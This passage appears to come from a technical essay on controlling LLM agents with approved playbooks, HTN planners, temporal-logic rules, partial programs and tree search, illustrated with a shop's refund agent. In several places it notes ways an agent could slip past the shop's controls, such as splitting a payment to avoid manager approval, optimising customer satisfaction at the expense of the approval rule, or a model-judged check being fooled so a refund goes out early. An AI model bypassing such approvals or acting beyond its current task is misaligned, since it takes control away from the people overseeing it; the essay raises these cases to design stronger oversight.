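- $t_1$ is a larger task, some method breaks it down in $S$ into $(r_1,\dots,r_j)$, and $P$ achieves $(r_1,\dots,r_j,t_2,\dots,t_k)$ from $S$.

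The search follows this definition almost line by line, so the proof of soundness is a short induction on the number of recursive calls. Every plan SHOP returns consists of approved breakdowns. However, the definition contains no separate goal, such as the customer having the money back. If someone wrote a "get approval" method for large amounts with no step for asking anyone, its plans would still count as achieving the task. So the people who approve the library have to check that each method does what its name describes.

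The guarantee also depends on actions having their stated effects. In the shop's world model, asking the manager puts an approval on record, but a real manager can refuse. The plan for the jacket would then continue to the refund anyway, unless the agent observes the refusal and plans again or a runtime check stops the payment.

Another weakness of SHOP as published is that only methods, not actions, have preconditions. If the shop wrote a method that mistakenly listed the refund before the identity check, the published procedure would return plans that pay people the shop has not identified. The pseudocode above also tests the preconditions of actions, so the same mistake makes the search fail. This duplicates some work but is probably worthwhile for payments.

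A search can also fail when the tools could have solved the case. In the travel example, SHOP finds no plan for someone without cash who wants to reach a park two miles away in bad weather. A person could walk there, but the library limits walking to half a mile in bad weather. In the jacket example, a weekend customer might suggest taking 100 in money and 40 in credit. The tools can do this and the rules permit it, but no method covers it, so the agent has to escalate if the customer won't accept credit alone. The shop may prefer this outcome, since splitting the payment is also a way to bypass the manager. ChatHTN, a later system, asks a language model to break down a task when no method covers it.

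SHOP can even miss a plan that its own library contains. Nau and colleagues prove completeness, but for an idealised procedure that chooses among methods "nondeterministically". They show that if a plan exists, at least one series of choices finds it. A real program has to try the choices in some order, and a bad choice may keep it searching forever. Suppose the shop adds a third method for *get approval*, which is to get approval later if nobody is on duty. The world model has no clock, so the predicted state stays the same, the condition still holds, and the planner puts *get approval* back on the list forever. This branch never fails, so the planner never tries store credit. A depth limit would end the loop but would also exclude any valid plan longer than the limit.

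Fixed ordering rules out other reasonable plans. If one truck has to deliver two parcels and each delivery is a separate task, SHOP completes the first delivery before it starts the second, for eight actions in total. Collecting both parcels first takes seven. Similarly, a customer returning two items would go through two identity checks. M-SHOP, a variant in the same report, accepts several task lists and interleaves their steps. It also protects facts that a later step needs, so the truck doesn't leave before someone has loaded the parcel.

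### Choosing a procedure without looking ahead

An agent can also choose from a stored library while it is acting. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a mobile robot called Flakey in the role of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. Each stored procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when it is useful, and a body, which is a network of subgoals. An interpreter compares the invocation conditions with the robot's current goals and beliefs, picks one of the procedures that fit, and starts on its first subgoal. It chooses procedures for that subgoal in the same way, and decides how to achieve later subgoals only when the robot reaches them.

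Georgeff and Lansky had two main reasons for deciding so late. Much of the information a plan needs becomes available only during execution, as when someone driving to the airport finds out which lane to take. Full planning can also take too long when something urgent happens. In their demonstration, the robot Flakey planned a route, left its room and found its way through corridors while avoiding obstacles. When an experimenter signalled a jet failure from a keyboard, Flakey interrupted what it was doing and ran a diagnosis that followed actual space shuttle procedures. The paper gives no success rates.

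However, PRS starts a procedure without first checking that the later subgoals are possible. For the jacket at the weekend, this would do little harm, because the agent would find no manager to ask and could then offer credit. But if a method paid 100 at once and then asked a manager about the remaining 40, PRS would pay the 100 before finding that no manager was available, while SHOP would find this out before paying anything. Look-ahead is most useful just before an irreversible action. On the other hand, if the manager goes home halfway through a case, SHOP's plan is out of date and it has to search again, whereas PRS would not yet have decided how to get the approval.

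The two designs overlap, because PRS can also plan ahead. The robot Flakey planned its routes with stored procedures, which worked out a path from a map of rooms and corridors before it set off. When several procedures fitted the situation, other procedures chose among them. A designer can therefore add look-ahead to PRS for the tasks that need it. An LLM agent working from a skills file resembles PRS much more than SHOP.

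### Forbidding patterns of states

A method library lists what the planner may do. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, instead list what it should avoid. Their planner, TLPLAN, needs no approved breakdowns. It may try any action whose preconditions hold, but it abandons a sequence as soon as the states along the way break a hand-written rule. The rules use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as $\Box$ ("always") and $\bigcirc$ ("in the next state"). The shop's rule about managers could read

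$$\Box\big((\text{price} > 100 \,\wedge\, \neg\text{approved}) \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\neg\text{refunded}\big)$$

This means that whenever the price is above 100 and no manager has approved, the next state must not contain a refund.

Waiting for a complete plan before testing the rule would save no search. TLPLAN therefore uses an algorithm called *progression*, which rewrites the rule at each state $w$ into whatever must hold from the next state onwards. For the two operators above,

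$$\text{Progress}(\Box f, w) = \text{Progress}(f, w) \wedge \Box f, \qquad \text{Progress}(\bigcirc f, w) = f$$

Once the order for 140 is on record without an approval, progression turns the rule into the formula "not refunded now, and the original rule still applies". If the planner tries the refund next, the new state contradicts the first half, so the formula becomes false and the planner drops that branch and everything after it. If the planner asks the manager instead, the first half holds and only the original rule remains, which now permits a refund because the approval is on record.

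Progression never discards a sequence that could still satisfy the rule. It can miss violations, though, especially of rules about what must happen *eventually*, because no finite series of states proves, for example, that a customer will never get an answer. The technique is therefore much better at enforcing prohibitions than obligations. TLPLAN is complete if the underlying search is complete and if, whenever a plan exists, at least one plan obeys the rules. Bacchus and Kabanza leave it to whoever writes the rules to ensure the second condition.

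A shop that used such rules would have to anticipate the double payment and forbid it, while the method library excluded it without anyone anticipating it. But prohibitions are easier to extend safely. A new one can only remove plans, so a reviewer mainly has to check whether it blocks something the shop needs. A new method can add plans, and it can combine with every other method that uses the same task. Bacchus and Kabanza see room for both kinds of knowledge, since some of it is easier to express as task breakdowns and some as sequences of states to avoid.

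### How much faster, and at what cost

Researchers first wrote down this kind of knowledge mainly to speed up planning, and the measured gains were very large. The tests below involve rearranging stacks of blocks and delivering parcels by truck and plane. Blackbox and IPP, two leading planners of the late 1990s, received only descriptions of the actions.

| Test | With hand-written knowledge | Without it |
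|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | TLPLAN: 100 blocks in about 8 minutes | Other planners: limit of about 11 or 12 blocks |
| Finding the shortest plan for blocks | TLPLAN: 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average | TLPLAN without rules: over 1,000 seconds for 7 blocks |
| 30 standard delivery problems | TLPLAN: 0.2 to 14.5 seconds each | Blackbox: 0.6 to 1,609 seconds each |
| 110 random problems with 10 to 60 parcels | SHOP: generally about ten times faster than TLPLAN | IPP: none solved within an hour |

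On the 30 standard problems, TLPLAN's advantage over Blackbox ranged from a factor of 2 to about 800, with a median near 58, even though Blackbox ran on a machine with far more memory. TLPLAN's plans were never longer than Blackbox's.

These comparisons favour the planners with hand-written knowledge, because a person had already solved part of the problem. For the blocks problems, Nau and colleagues gave SHOP an encoding of a published algorithm that finds near-optimal plans quickly. Georgievski and Aiello (2015), in a survey of HTN planning, attribute its speed to knowledge that contains more of the solution than classical planning had envisaged. The size of the gap also reflects the older rival planners used in the tests. Neither set of tests included FF, which searches forward without hand-written guidance and was one of the best performers in the planning competition of 2000.

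A playbook is meant to have people write much of the solution, and faster search is a secondary benefit. Speed matters little for the refund agent, because a computer can check all 7,776 sequences almost instantly, but it starts to matter with larger tool sets. With 26 tools, as in the longer tool list that Nandi and colleagues tested, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of ten actions.

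Writing the library takes effort, even for simple domains. For a reduced delivery problem in which a truck in one city can only load, drive and unload, SHOP's library still has seven methods, several of which only track what each parcel needs next. M-SHOP does this tracking itself and needs three methods. UM-Translog, a larger delivery domain with different kinds of cargo and vehicle, required 43 actions and 66 methods for SHOP, including ten ways to carry a package. Nau, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues (2001), in *Total-Order Planning with Partially Ordered Subtasks*, reduced this work with SHOP2, which lets a method leave the order of its smaller tasks partly open. In one test domain, they could easily write a much simpler library than SHOP's and get plans of similar quality in less time.

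There is little evidence on how much effort it takes to write temporal rules, and Bacchus and Kabanza call the best of it anecdotal. Undergraduates in their first AI course wrote effective rules for TLPLAN. One student built a car-pool planner that produced 50-step plans in about a minute, with rules that pruned over 80% of the states the search generated. Ideas such as not driving to a place where there is nothing to do could be reused across transport problems. Rule writers could also start with a crude rule, see where the planner wasted time, and add another. But when blocks had to be stacked on a table with only three free spaces, the simple rules worked only for small problems. A more complete strategy took several pages and, as Bacchus and Kabanza acknowledge, came close to being a program for that one domain.

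This affects approval as well as labour. A returns manager can read the five methods in the refund table and object to one of them, but few could do the same with a method that increases a counter to stop a truck from leaving. Bacchus and Kabanza criticise an older planner, PRODIGY, on similar grounds. Its 11 rules for the blocks problem referred to the planner's internal workings, such as the difference between a "candidate goal" and the "current goal", so knowing about blocks was not enough to write them. Even with those rules, PRODIGY failed on six of ten problems with nine blocks.

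## Scripts that leave choices open to look-ahead search

A returns manager who would struggle with a temporal rule may still be able to read an ordinary script, and a script doesn't have to settle everything in advance. A *partial program* fixes most of the steps and marks the rest as choice points, which search or learning settles later. The shop's version might look like this:

```
handle_return(order):
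    find the order
    check identity
    inspect the return
    choose one:
        A. ask the manager if the price is above 100, then refund
        B. give store credit
        C. pass the case to a person
```

The programmer decides how much to leave open. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) describes the two extremes for GOLOG, a language for programming robots and other agents. The program $a_1; a_2; \dots; a_n$ lists every action in order, while a program that repeats "take any action" until it reaches the goal leaves every choice to search. The shop's script is close to the first extreme because it leaves only one choice open.

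### Programs with choice states

Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, worked out what such a program guarantees. They model the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A *policy* picks an action in every state, and its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less.

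The partial program is a hierarchy of abstract machines (HAM), and each machine has four types of state. An *action* state does something in the environment, a *call* state starts another machine as a subroutine, a *choice* state leaves the next step open, and a *stop* state returns control to the caller. Running program $H$ in environment $M$ gives a combined process, $H \circ M$, whose states pair a position in the program with a state of the world. More than one move is possible only at the choice states, so Parr and Russell remove all the other states. They prove that the best policy for the smaller process that remains is also the best policy the program permits in the original environment.

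An agent can learn that policy by trial and error. Let $Q([s,m],a)$ be its estimate of the value of making choice $a$ at program position $m$ in world state $s$. When it arrives at the next choice point, $[t,n]$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q([s,m],a) \leftarrow Q([s,m],a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \beta\,V([t,n]) - Q([s,m],a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward since the last choice, $\beta$ is the discount for the time that has passed, $V$ is the value of the best option at the new choice point, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In any finite MDP, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the best choice at every choice point, provided the agent keeps exploring and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The agent needs no world model, but it learns from real attempts, so a shop that used this method would have to issue some bad refunds before the agent learned to avoid them.

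Parr and Russell tested both approaches on a maze with about 3,600 states. A robot had to get from the top left corner to a goal, and one move in five sent it sideways. The top level of their three-level program chose a direction at each junction, the middle level chose among four ways to deal with obstacles, and the bottom level carried out the moves.

| Method | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
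| Planning with a known model | 185 seconds, plus 866 to build the small process | 4,544 seconds |
| Learning by trial | 270,000 steps | 9,000,000 steps for the same level |

Even after 20 million steps, the unrestricted learner had not caught up with the restricted one. Parr and Russell point out that the speed comes from the knowledge in the program. The planning figures also compare slightly different results, since the unrestricted planner found the optimal policy and the restricted one found a good policy.

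In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2000) extended the language with parameters, memory variables and interrupts, and proved the same guarantees for it. Their test robot delivered mail and patrolled a building while keeping its battery charged and its camera lens clean. The environment had 38,400 states but only 7,816 choice points, and the number of values to learn fell from 307,200 to 15,800. The robot's program needed 9 machines, down from 63 in the older language, mainly because one routine for crossing a room could take the direction as a parameter. A person who has to approve the shorter program has much less to read, though the robot learns no faster with it.

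### What a restriction costs

These theorems promise the best policy *within* the program, which may be well short of the best policy the tools would allow. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best unrestricted policy, $V_H^*$ the value of the best policy that script $H$ permits, and $V^{\hat\pi}$ the value of the policy $\hat\pi$ that the search actually returns. Then

$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{(V^* - V_H^*)}_{\text{cost of the restriction}} + \underbrace{(V_H^* - V^{\hat\pi})}_{\text{search error}}$$

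This holds because $V_H^*$ cancels. Neither part can be negative as long as the agent stays within the script. More computation or better predictions can reduce search error, but only changing the script can reduce the loss from the restriction.

Suppose the shop handling the weekend return of the 140 jacket scores outcomes from 0 to 10. Paying 100 in money and 40 in credit scores 9, credit alone scores 7, and passing the case to a person, who will deal with it on Monday, scores 4. The script has no option for splitting the payment, which lowers the best available score by 2, to 7. If the search wrongly predicts that the customer will refuse credit, the agent passes the case on and scores 4. The search error loses another 3 points, making the total shortfall 5.

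Adding the split payment to the script removes the loss caused by the restriction, but it also adds an option that the search can misjudge. Suppose that with the original script, the search picks credit in 90% of cases and passes the other 10% to a person. With the wider script, it picks the split payment in 40% of cases, credit in 20%, and a person in 40%.

| Script | Best outcome permitted | Average outcome | Cost of restriction | Search error | Shortfall |
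|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit or a person | 7 | 6.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Split payment, credit or a person | 9 | 6.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

With these invented numbers, the wider script does slightly worse. A better search would reverse the result.

The calculation also depends on what the score includes. If the score measured only how pleased the customer is, the best unrestricted policy would be to refund the whole 140 at once without a manager's approval, and the shop's approval rule would appear as a loss in the formula. The loss from a restriction therefore matters only when the score includes what the rule is meant to protect.

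### Puppet Search

*Puppet Search* (Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, 2015) applied the idea to StarCraft, a war game in which both players command many units at once. There are far too many possible moves to search directly. Each script can play a whole game by itself but exposes its open choices to a search procedure, which simulates the result of each option for both players. The agent then follows the chosen script until it needs a new decision.

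They wrote four scripts, all rushes, which sacrifice long-term growth for an early attack. One attacked quickly with cheap units called Zealots, one attacked somewhat later with stronger Dragoons, one mixed the two, and one waited for the powerful Dark Templars. The only choice left open was which script to follow. The opponents were six programs from a 2014 StarCraft competition, and each pairing played 100 games. The table gives the percentage of games won.

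| Player | Ximp | Skynet | UAlbertaBot | Xelnaga | Aiur | MooseBot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealots | 0 | 42 | 47 | 78 | 68 | 63 | 49.7 |
| Dragoons | 28 | 31 | 13 | 42 | 56 | 19 | 31.5 |
| Zealots and Dragoons | 6 | 20 | 3 | 18 | 54 | 18 | 19.8 |
| Dark Templars | 1 | 72 | 2 | 84 | 77 | 9 | 40.8 |
| Best script for each opponent | 28 | 72 | 47 | 84 | 77 | 63 | 61.8 |
| Puppet Search | 3 | 55 | 42 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 51.8 |

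On average, Puppet Search did no better than the Zealot script, since the two-point difference is well within chance. It did win at least half its games against four opponents, while the Zealot script did so against three. The table shows both kinds of loss. No script won more than 28% of its games against Ximp, which suggests that a set of four rushes was the wrong restriction for that opponent. The ten-point gap between Puppet Search and the best script for each opponent comes from search error and probably understates it, because switching scripts during a game can beat any single script, as seems to have happened against MooseBot.

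Much of the search error probably came from the simulator. Barriga and colleagues couldn't run StarCraft's own engine forwards, so they combined a program that predicts the economy, another that predicts battles, and their own rough model of unit movement. They avoided Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating play onwards from it, because it would have relied heavily on the inaccurate predictions of battles and movement. They instead used a form of alpha-beta search, which looks a limited distance ahead, assumes each side picks its best option, and scores the resulting position with a formula. This search also used the simulator, to look four to seven minutes of game time ahead. The tests made the program's task easier by pausing the game for six seconds whenever it needed a new plan and by starting the search from a full view of the map.

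*Game Tree Search Based on Non-Deterministic Action Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, 2017) repeated the test in µRTS, a simpler research game that the search could simulate accurately. On large maps, the best version of Puppet Search won 88.0% of its tournament games, while the best fixed script won 46.7%. On the smallest map, a fixed script that attacks immediately with its workers won 76.5%, more than any version of Puppet Search.

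They also added a second choice point, whether to build another base. When the program used alpha-beta search and kept each plan for several seconds, this raised the win rate on the large maps from 83.0% to 88.0% but cut it on the smallest map from 68.5% to 22.6%. When the program made a new plan for every action, the win rate on the smallest map fell only from 70.8% to 63.8%. An extra choice can apparently do a lot of harm if the agent commits to it for too long.

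The search also produced behaviour that was in none of the scripts. It often began with the worker attack, switched to a script that trained stronger units, and set the earlier workers to gathering resources, although every script allowed only one worker to gather. An organisation that approves scripts separately should therefore also check what happens when an agent switches between them.

### When more search makes the choice worse

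Puppet Search picks one script for the whole army. Churchill and Buro (2013), in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, instead pick a script for each unit, such as "attack the closest enemy" or "back away while reloading". With four scripts and 50 units, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. Their algorithm goes through the units one at a time, simulates a battle with each script for that unit while keeping the other units' scripts fixed, and chooses the best, so a full pass takes only 200 simulations. It beat alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search in battles of up to 50 units a side, with 40 milliseconds for each decision.

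The algorithm can then improve the enemy's assignments in the same way and go back to improve its own against them. Moraes, Mariño and Lelis (2018), in *Nested-Greedy Search for Adversarial Real-Time Games*, found that this alternation may never settle. In their example, the player chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, the enemy replies with *e* or *f*, and the numbers are the player's payoff:

| Player's action | Enemy plays *e* | Enemy plays *f* |
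|---|---|---|
| *a* | −2 | 2 |
| *b* | 2 | −2 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the search starts with *a* against *e*. The player's best answer to *e* is *b*, the enemy's best answer to *b* is *f*, the player's best answer to *f* is *a*, and the enemy's best answer to *a* is *e*, so the cycle repeats. The search evaluates *c* in every round but never picks it, although *c* guarantees a payoff of 1 and the other two actions can lose 2.

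Moraes and colleagues showed the flaw's effect in µRTS by playing the basic algorithm against a version that ran one extra round of replies, with no time limit for either. The version that searched more lost 74–88% of its matches, depending on the map. Their fix, Nested-Greedy Search, approximates the best reply to each candidate action before comparing candidates. It needs many more simulations, but it won 866 of 1,120 matches in a timed tournament on small and medium maps, compared with 493 for the basic algorithm.

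Most of the shop's customers are honest, but someone committing fraud may adapt to how the agent behaves. An agent that assumes customers are honest and won't change their behavior could conclude that inspecting returns is a waste of time. It would be safer to compare how well each option works after dishonest customers have adapted to it.

### How Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort

Most recent work on search for LLM agents uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures in many short rounds. Each round follows the tree down from the current state, adds a new state at the end, estimates how well things go from there, and updates the average score of every action along the way. The estimate may come from simulated play or from a scoring function. On the way down, the usual rule picks the action that maximises

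$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average score so far of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and $c$ controls how much it explores. The square root is large for actions with few tries, so the search returns to them occasionally in case their early scores were unlucky.

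Suppose the refund agent has run ten rounds from its choice point, with scores between 0 and 1 and $c = 1$:

| Option | Tries | Average score | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Store credit | 3 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Pass to a person | 1 | 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.82 |

In the next round, the search tries passing the case to a person, even though that option has the lowest average. If it scores 0.3 again, its total falls to about 1.40 and the search moves on to store credit. After the last round, the agent typically takes the action with the most visits or the highest average.

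Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *ChatSOP*, combined MCTS with a written procedure and measured their effects separately. Their data covers 53 kinds of conversation in Chinese, such as activating a bank card, each with a procedure graph. GPT-4o took the correct action in 69.6% of turns with neither, 82.1% with the procedure in the prompt, and 86.4% with both the procedure and search. It got every turn right in 22.7%, 43.4% and 46.3% of conversations, respectively, so most of its gain came from the procedure. Search helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its share of fully correct conversations from 28.6% with the procedure alone to 38.5%.

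These results are for models from 2024, and a business using a current model might gain less from search. With Llama 3 70B, search raised the price of a turn from about 5 cents to 46. Li and colleagues also let the search pick actions that aren't in the procedure, such as another attempt at persuasion. This makes the agent more flexible, but the procedure then guides the search without limiting it.

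### Restricting what an LLM agent can search

Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, enforce limits inside the search. A language model turns an instruction into pairs that each contain an intent in plain words and a constraint that code can test. In the board game Risk, one pair might be "reinforce a border" and "place 5 troops on Territory A". If $\kappa(a) = 1$ means that action $a$ satisfies the constraint, the search may only expand

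$$A_\kappa(s) = \{a \in A(s) \mid \kappa(a) = 1\}$$

Before adding the model's proposed actions to the tree, the system discards those that fail. The selection rule also adds the term $\lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid s, \kappa)$, which favours actions to which the model assigns higher probability.

The main test was to place troops in Risk according to a player's written strategy, with 1,053 examples. The others were writing code for 3D objects, solving mathematical problems and answering graduate-level science questions. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

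| Task | One direct prompt or written reasoning | MCTS alone | MCTS with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, distance from the correct placement (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 3D objects, code that runs | 92.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.1% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Math-500, harder mathematics | 79.2% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 65.9% | 65.1% | 70.2% |

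In Risk, unrestricted search did worse than asking the model directly, and restricted search did better than both. On the other tasks, restricted search improved only slightly on unrestricted search, except on the science questions, where the gain was larger. Alrashedy and colleagues also compared restricting the search with filtering its results afterwards, on 100 Risk examples. Restricting the search gave an error of 0.75 and took 9.8 seconds, compared with 0.86 and 13.6 seconds for filtering, because the search did not continue with plans that broke a constraint early.

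The restriction is weaker than a playbook, though. The language model writes the constraints, nobody approves them, and a misread instruction can rule out the best action. Another language model does the final check for the 3D objects and the mathematics. If no candidate satisfies the constraint, the algorithm falls back to a second test and continues, whereas an agent with an approved playbook should escalate. Filtering before expansion is still useful, and a shop could do it with its own approved rules instead of the generated ones.

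Choice points have also returned in code for LLM agents. In *EnCompass*, by Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2025), a programmer writes an ordinary Python workflow and adds the statement `branchpoint()` before each unreliable step, usually a call to a language model. The system can then save the program's state there, run the step several times, and continue from the results that score best. The programmer can change the search method without rewriting the workflow. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports that search raised a Java-to-Python translation agent's accuracy from 15% to 40%, and that adding search took 75 lines of code with EnCompass instead of 423 without it. Running a step several times works well for translation because a bad draft does no harm, unlike a wrong refund.

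### What serves as the world model

According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a common design uses the same language model to suggest actions and predict their results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system called RAP, in which a model with 33 billion parameters searched over its own predictions and was better at rearranging blocks than GPT-4 reasoning without search. But every prediction requires a model call and may introduce a new error.

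The language model can also write the world model once, as code. *TESS* (2026) generates one Python function for each type of action in a simulated household, so opening a fridge and opening a cabinet share a function. The household needs a few dozen functions. The refund agent would need six, few enough for a person to read and approve along with the playbook. *Mind-Studio* (2026) tests its generated code by simulating several steps of a video game and comparing the predicted picture with the real one. A shop could similarly test its code against its records of past returns.

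In *GATS*, Williams and Nowicki (2026) describe a planner that predicts the result of an action from three sources, starting with the one that needs the least compute. It first looks for an exact specification of the action, with preconditions and effects. If there is none, it uses the most frequent result in past logs, and it calls a language model only if the logs have no result either. The planner chooses among actions with a rule like the one above and scores a predicted state by $10/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of steps still needed to reach the goal. A state from which the goal is unreachable scores 0.

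On 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and limited resources, GATS reached the goal every time. LATS, a tree search that asks a language model to propose and score actions, succeeded on 92%, and a ReAct agent without search on 64%. On 120 harder tasks, the success rates were 100%, 88.9% and 23.9%. GATS made no model calls while planning, and LATS made about 37 per task. However, the benchmark gave GATS exact specifications for every action, so it predicted the effects of actions without using the logs or the language model. LATS had to guess those effects using Llama 3.2, an older open model. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of knowing exactly what the tools do. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge this advantage, and their guarantee that GATS follows a shortest path to the goal holds only when its model of the actions is exact.

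Few shops could specify the manager's decision exactly, so GATS would predict that step from its logs. Its confidence in a logged prediction depends only on how many times someone has taken the action, and reaches 100% after ten. If the manager had approved six of the last ten requests, GATS would predict approval with full confidence, and its plans would assume refunds that four in ten customers might not get.

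### Wrong predictions and actions that cannot be undone

Small errors in a world model add up over a long plan. Suppose that at every step the predicted probabilities of the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves that the predicted value of a plan with $H$ steps is then off by at most

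$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit is 0.12 for four steps and 3.8 for twenty. This is the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. Still, looking further ahead can make decisions worse. On four simulated control tasks, *HaM-World* (2026) got the best results by looking 6 to 14 steps ahead. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than at the default setting, and planning took three to five times as long. *POMRL* (2022) similarly concludes that the best planning horizon is shorter when a model is learned from less data.

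Average accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a world model is good enough for planning. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compared 48 models of a grid world and found that the most accurate ones included both the best and some of the worst for planning. Plan quality depended on whether the errors affected facts that the planner uses. The refund agent's model needs to predict the manager's answer correctly, but not the wording of a customer's reply. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that the model with the best one-step predictions was the worst for long plans, though it compared only three models, which also differed in how much history they could use.

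Planning again after every real observation corrects many of these errors, but it comes too late when the action was irreversible. GATS includes tasks that test this directly, such as a maze in which doors lock behind the agent. Both tree searches solved all of these, and the agent without search solved none. IndiGolog, a successor of GOLOG, has an operator for such situations. *SmartPM* (2018) defines it for a partial program $\delta$:

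$$\mathrm{Trans}(\Sigma(\delta), s, \Sigma(\delta'), s') \iff \mathrm{Trans}(\delta, s, \delta', s') \wedge \exists s^*.\ \mathrm{Do}(\delta', s', s^*)$$

The agent may take a step from state $s$ to $s'$ only if the program allows that step and the rest of the program, $\delta'$, can still run to completion from $s'$. A programmer can apply this operator to the risky part of a script and let the rest execute normally.

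The test depends on the accuracy of the world model, because a script passes if the model predicts just one acceptable way to finish. If the model predicts that the manager always approves, a script that pays part of the refund before requesting approval for the rest will pass. To rule this out, the model has to include the possibility of a refusal, and the designer has to require an acceptable way to finish after either answer.

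## What the language model does inside the loop

A designer who combines a playbook with a planner must decide what work to leave to the language model. The planner can break a task down and let the model carry out each step. Or the model can suggest steps, which the planner checks before adding them to the plan. The model can also write the planning problem or the methods before planning starts. This choice affects approval because it determines who or what writes the procedure the agent follows.

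| The model's job | Who writes the methods | What code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out steps | People | The order of the steps |
| Propose steps | People, with the model filling gaps | Each action's preconditions and the result of each task |
| Write the problem or the methods | The model | Whether the plan solves the problem as the model wrote it |

### Carrying out steps that a planner sets

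*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) describes ProcLLM, a system in which the model works through a task network that people write in ordinary language. A program keeps the list of open tasks and shows the model only the first one.

```
run(tasks, methods):
    break down the first task with the first matching method,
        until no method matches
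    repeat up to 100 times, or until tasks is empty:
        command = model(first task, notes, recent commands, last output)
        if command is "verify":
            if a second model call accepts the result:
                remove the first task and break down the next
        else:
            carry out the command (read, write or append to a file)
```

In one example, a user wants to fly from Detroit to San Diego. The methods split the task into understanding the request and choosing a flight out, a flight back and a place to stay. For the flight out, the model writes a short program that searches a flight database. The system runs the program, and the output lists one flight for $720. The model then has to copy the flight number and price into its notes and give the verify command. A second model call compares the notes with the request and either accepts them or returns feedback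 for another attempt.

Hsiao and colleagues expected this to help because the model has to deal with less information at a time. If the model completes subtask $j$ with probability $P_j$, then breaking a task into $n$ subtasks improves the chance of success when

$$P(\text{whole task}) < \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_j$$

They tested the idea on 43 travel requests, which they had simplified to one destination and three bookings in a fixed order. For each booking, the table gives the percentage of requests in which the model got that booking and all earlier ones right.

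| Model | Task network | Flight out | Flight back | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Written by people | 81.4 | 60.5 | 39.5 |
| Nemotron 70b | None | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 70b | Written by people | 53.5 | 41.9 | 11.6 |

With the network, GPT-oss-120b got the first flight right in 35 cases, both flights in 26 and all three bookings in 17. Its success rates at the three steps, counting only cases with no earlier errors, were 81%, 74% and 65%. Together these rates mean it got all three bookings right in only 40% of cases, because the individual steps can be unreliable even when the task is broken down correctly.

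The network also improved results on the other three tests. When the models had to find a dish that could be made from a list of ingredients, it raised GPT-oss-120b's success rate from 0% to 25% and Nemotron's from 50% to 80%, over 20 problems. On larger block-stacking problems, GPT-oss-120b's success rate stayed at 70% with the network but fell below 5% without it. The much smaller GPT-oss-20b with a network beat GPT-oss-120b without one.

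The comparison with no network exaggerates the benefit. The system shows the model only the output of its last command, so the model has to take notes. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b often alternated between reading the request and the problem description until it ran out of attempts. Hsiao and colleagues could prevent this on some problems by mentioning the notes in the goal, so part of the gain came from a reminder to write things down. The reminder can't explain the whole gain, because Nemotron took notes without prompting and still got only one of 43 first flights right.

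ProcLLM also does much less planning than SHOP. Its methods have no conditions, so it uses the first one whose name matches the task. Given the shop's two methods for settling a return, it would always pick whichever came first in the file. It never backtracks, so if an expensive flight leaves too little money for a hotel, it keeps requesting a hotel.

Two other features matter more to a shop that wants control over its agent. A language model decides whether each step is finished, so a convincing email could pass as an identity check. The network also controls only which task the model sees. The model can write any code and call any available tool at every step, so it could issue a refund when its current task is to check identity. To limit the model's actions to the current task, the shop would have to change the tool list at each step or add a runtime check.

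### Proposing steps that a planner checks

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, put the planner in charge of the whole plan and used ChatGPT only to fill gaps. Their planner runs the same search as SHOP until it reaches a task that no method can complete. It then asks ChatGPT for a series of actions that would do the job, adds them to the list and continues. The part of the search that handles larger tasks becomes:

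```
    for each method of first whose conditions hold in state:
        result = plan(state, smaller tasks + check(first) + rest)
        if result is not FAIL: return result

    steps = actions that ChatGPT suggests for first
    return plan(state, steps + check(first) + rest)
```

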